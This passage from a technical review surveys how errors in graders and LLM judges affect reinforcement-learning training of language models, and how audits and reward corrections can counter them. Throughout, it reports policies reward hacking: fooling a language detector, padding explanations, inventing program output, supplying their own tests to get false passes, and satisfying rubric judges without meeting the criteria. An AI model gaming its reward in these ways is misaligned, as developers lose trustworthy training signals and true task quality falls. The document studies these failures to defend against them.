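|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's grader | 0.184 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 0.214 |
| LLM judge | 0.222 | 0.373 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Skywork | 0.217 | 0.352 | 0.079 | 0.153 |

Always predicting the base rate would score 0.249 on PPE, so Skywork was only slightly better even after calibration. It did best on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which resemble its training data. The researchers didn't train a policy with it, so these results don't show which grader would train a better policy.

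Calibrating FuturixAI's grader with a hundred labels from the new domain helped most on code, where it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.142 to 0.090. Code's higher base rate of correct answers can't explain the original error. Before calibration, answers scored above 0.9 were correct 87% of the time in maths, where 36% of all answers were correct. Label shift alone, to code's base rate of 60%, would raise that figure to 95%, but on code it was only 74%. The paper's explanation is that a model can't detect which hidden tests will fail by reading code without running it.

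### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only the share of good answers in a grader's training data and then train a policy with each version. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) comes closest. About 87% of the sentences used to train its reward model were correct, and the researchers gave the model extra reward for spotting incorrect ones, which they report improved performance. But they changed the training reward, not the mix of labels, so the result doesn't show the effect of label balance alone.

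### Random errors

Most controlled experiments start with a reliable checker and corrupt its outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which flipping all the rewards for 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as expected when Youden's J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so J alone doesn't determine how much noise a model tolerates.

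The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. In another study in the survey, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that many groups contain only right answers or only wrong ones. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy still learns nothing from it, but flipping only some of them creates a false difference between the answers. In a group of eight correct answers, giving each reward a 10% chance of being flipped creates a false difference 57% of the time.

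*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared random grading errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. The researchers trained two models for 500 steps on sums with decimals, using four answers per problem. Both models' training accuracy started at roughly 20%.

| Grader's errors | Qwen3-1.7B, final accuracy | OLMo3-7B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
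| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a harmless phrase | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a phrase tied to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper concludes that random grading errors slow training but have little effect on the final result. Qwen's results fit that conclusion, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the experiment can't show that.

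### Errors that the policy can learn

Rejecting right answers in one format did little harm, because the models stopped using that format. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

Wrongly accepted answers were more harmful than wrongly rejected ones. When the grader accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the reward barely favored exact answers over approximate ones.

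The two phrases in the table led to different results because they accompanied different behaviour. The harmless phrase appeared in answers that were otherwise mostly sound, while the other led the models to imitate running a program and then invent its output. The researchers measured this difference as the average advantage, under a perfect grader, of answers that contained a given phrase. Training usually collapsed if the phrase was common at the start and its answers were worse than average. If it was common but its answers were better than average, accuracy rose and then levelled off too low. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to disappear.

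A grader with a lower error rate can do more harm. Accepting approximate answers only above or only below the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it produced fewer errors at the start. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations instead of final answers. A model had to say whether a security policy allowed an action and which facts determined the decision. The researchers could calculate exactly which facts mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

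One imperfect grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize citing irrelevant facts. The model learned to cite far more facts than it needed. The grader's average score reached 0.94, but true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised true quality to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another.

Another grader checked only the decision, which the model almost always got right. In 137 of 150 steps, all the rewards in each group were equal, so the model learned nothing from those steps. A third type of grader sometimes confused related facts, but this rarely changed the ranking of explanations. The paper calls such errors harmless, although one of the two runs with this grader finished 0.10 below the matching run with exact rewards.

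Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The decision-only grader did so 50% of the time, the one that ignored irrelevant facts 21%, and the one that confused related facts 3%. A grader whose only error was a wrong base rate would never prefer the worse of two answers to the same prompt, so a wrong base rate is one of the milder errors by this measure. However, the measure does not account for how far apart the scores are.

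### Training with real LLM judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with LLM judges that check an answer against a list of criteria. The policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at 0.293 at step 200. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The weaker judge's average error rates were a poor guide to its errors during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, it wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, which gives a J of 0.83. But as training went on, the share of its new acceptances that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%, so the policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria.

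A judge's agreement with a trusted reference only roughly predicts how well a policy trained with that judge will perform. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, policies trained on health questions scored 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap judge, and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed better with the reference judges than Grok 4.20 did. Very weak judges could still do harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its starting point.

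This is less surprising given how GRPO works. The paper measured agreement by F1, which depends on the base rate and treats all criteria equally, while GRPO trains the policy by comparing weighted totals between answers to the same question. A judge that is too strict or too lenient by the same amount on every answer can have a poor F1 and still give the right advantages.

### Correcting rewards with known error rates

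If developers know a grader's error rates, they can correct each reward with the Rogan-Gladen formula:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

For our usual grader, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5. The reward then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The formula doesn't use the base rate, so pure label shift doesn't affect it.

But GRPO cancels this correction when it standardises the rewards. Gupta and Joshi explain that the methods they surveyed therefore apply their corrections after that step. If the error rates are the same for every answer, the correction mainly makes the updates larger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes one such method as effectively a change in learning rate. Such a correction can make up for slow learning, but it can't identify which answers the grader passed by mistake.

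One variant of the correction needs only one error rate, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. Developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second model. With simulated errors that depended on format, this correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real rule-based checkers, corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In a separate study that estimated reward models' error rates from labelled answers, the gain was up to 6.7 points in maths.

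The variant failed when the wrong reference answers came from the policy's own common mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. A fixed correction would also become outdated as the policy's mistakes became more convincing.

### Checking some answers during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers can't tell from the grader's verdicts alone which accepted answers are wrong. If a grader accepts two kinds of answer, the training record looks the same whether both are correct or only one is. Developers therefore need another source of true labels for at least some answers.

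The simulations also suggest how the base rate could matter. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, training improved the policy. At 30%, the policy improved and then got worse, and at 50% it got worse from the start. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is one minus precision, so it is higher when good answers are rare.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Without audits, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Their method uses mistakes found in audits to push the model away from similar answers, while limiting the effect on the overall acceptance rate. It reached 97.2% correct when it audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

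Replacing the grader's reward with the true label on audited answers may not correct a flawed reward. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on arithmetic with a reward that favoured copying a suggested answer that was right only 30% of the time. Accuracy ended at 32%. Using the true label as the reward on a random 5% of answers also gave 32%, because the reward on the other 95% still favoured copying.

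A doubly robust correction worked far better. If a model predicts that an answer is good with probability g, and developers audit a share a of answers at random, the reward is:

g for an unaudited answer

g + (truth − g) / a for an audited one

Suppose g is 0.9, the answer is wrong and a is 5%. The reward is 0.9 without an audit and −17.1 with one, so the average reward is zero. The method applies prediction-powered inference to single rewards. With 5% of answers audited, the version that learned fastest reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.2% when Wang checked every answer. It used about 1,300 labels during training instead of 25,600, plus 4,096 beforehand to build the prediction model.

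Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that random audits could fail even with a penalty for false passes. In their programming task, the model could pass by supplying its own tests. The reward was 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for an ordinary failure. The researchers audited a third of the passes and changed the reward to −2.5 for any that were false. A false pass still earned 1.5 on average, more than an ordinary failure. Late in training, false passes made up 46% to 56% of answers with random audits and 53% with none.

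Auditing whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, nearly eliminated false passes within about ten steps and used half as many labels. One reason is that GRPO gives a pass more weight when its group has few passes. In a group of 16, a single pass has an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 passes has an advantage of 0.56. In groups with few passes, each pass was also more likely to be false, as Bayes' rule predicts if good answers are rarer there. Early in training, 55% to 63% of these audits found a false pass, compared with 44% to 46% when the researchers chose groups at random.

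In a second task, Li and colleagues tested two corrections that match full auditing on average. Both greatly reduced false passes, but the resulting policies were 6 to 12 points less accurate than those trained with targeted audits. Full auditing came within about two points of the targeted method, which used 28% as many labels. The lower accuracy therefore came from noise and from which answers the researchers audited, not from the full-auditing update that the corrections estimate.

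How many true labels a developer needs also depends on how badly the faulty grader harms training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to rescue runs that had levelled off too low, but preventing collapse required using one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty grader, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.
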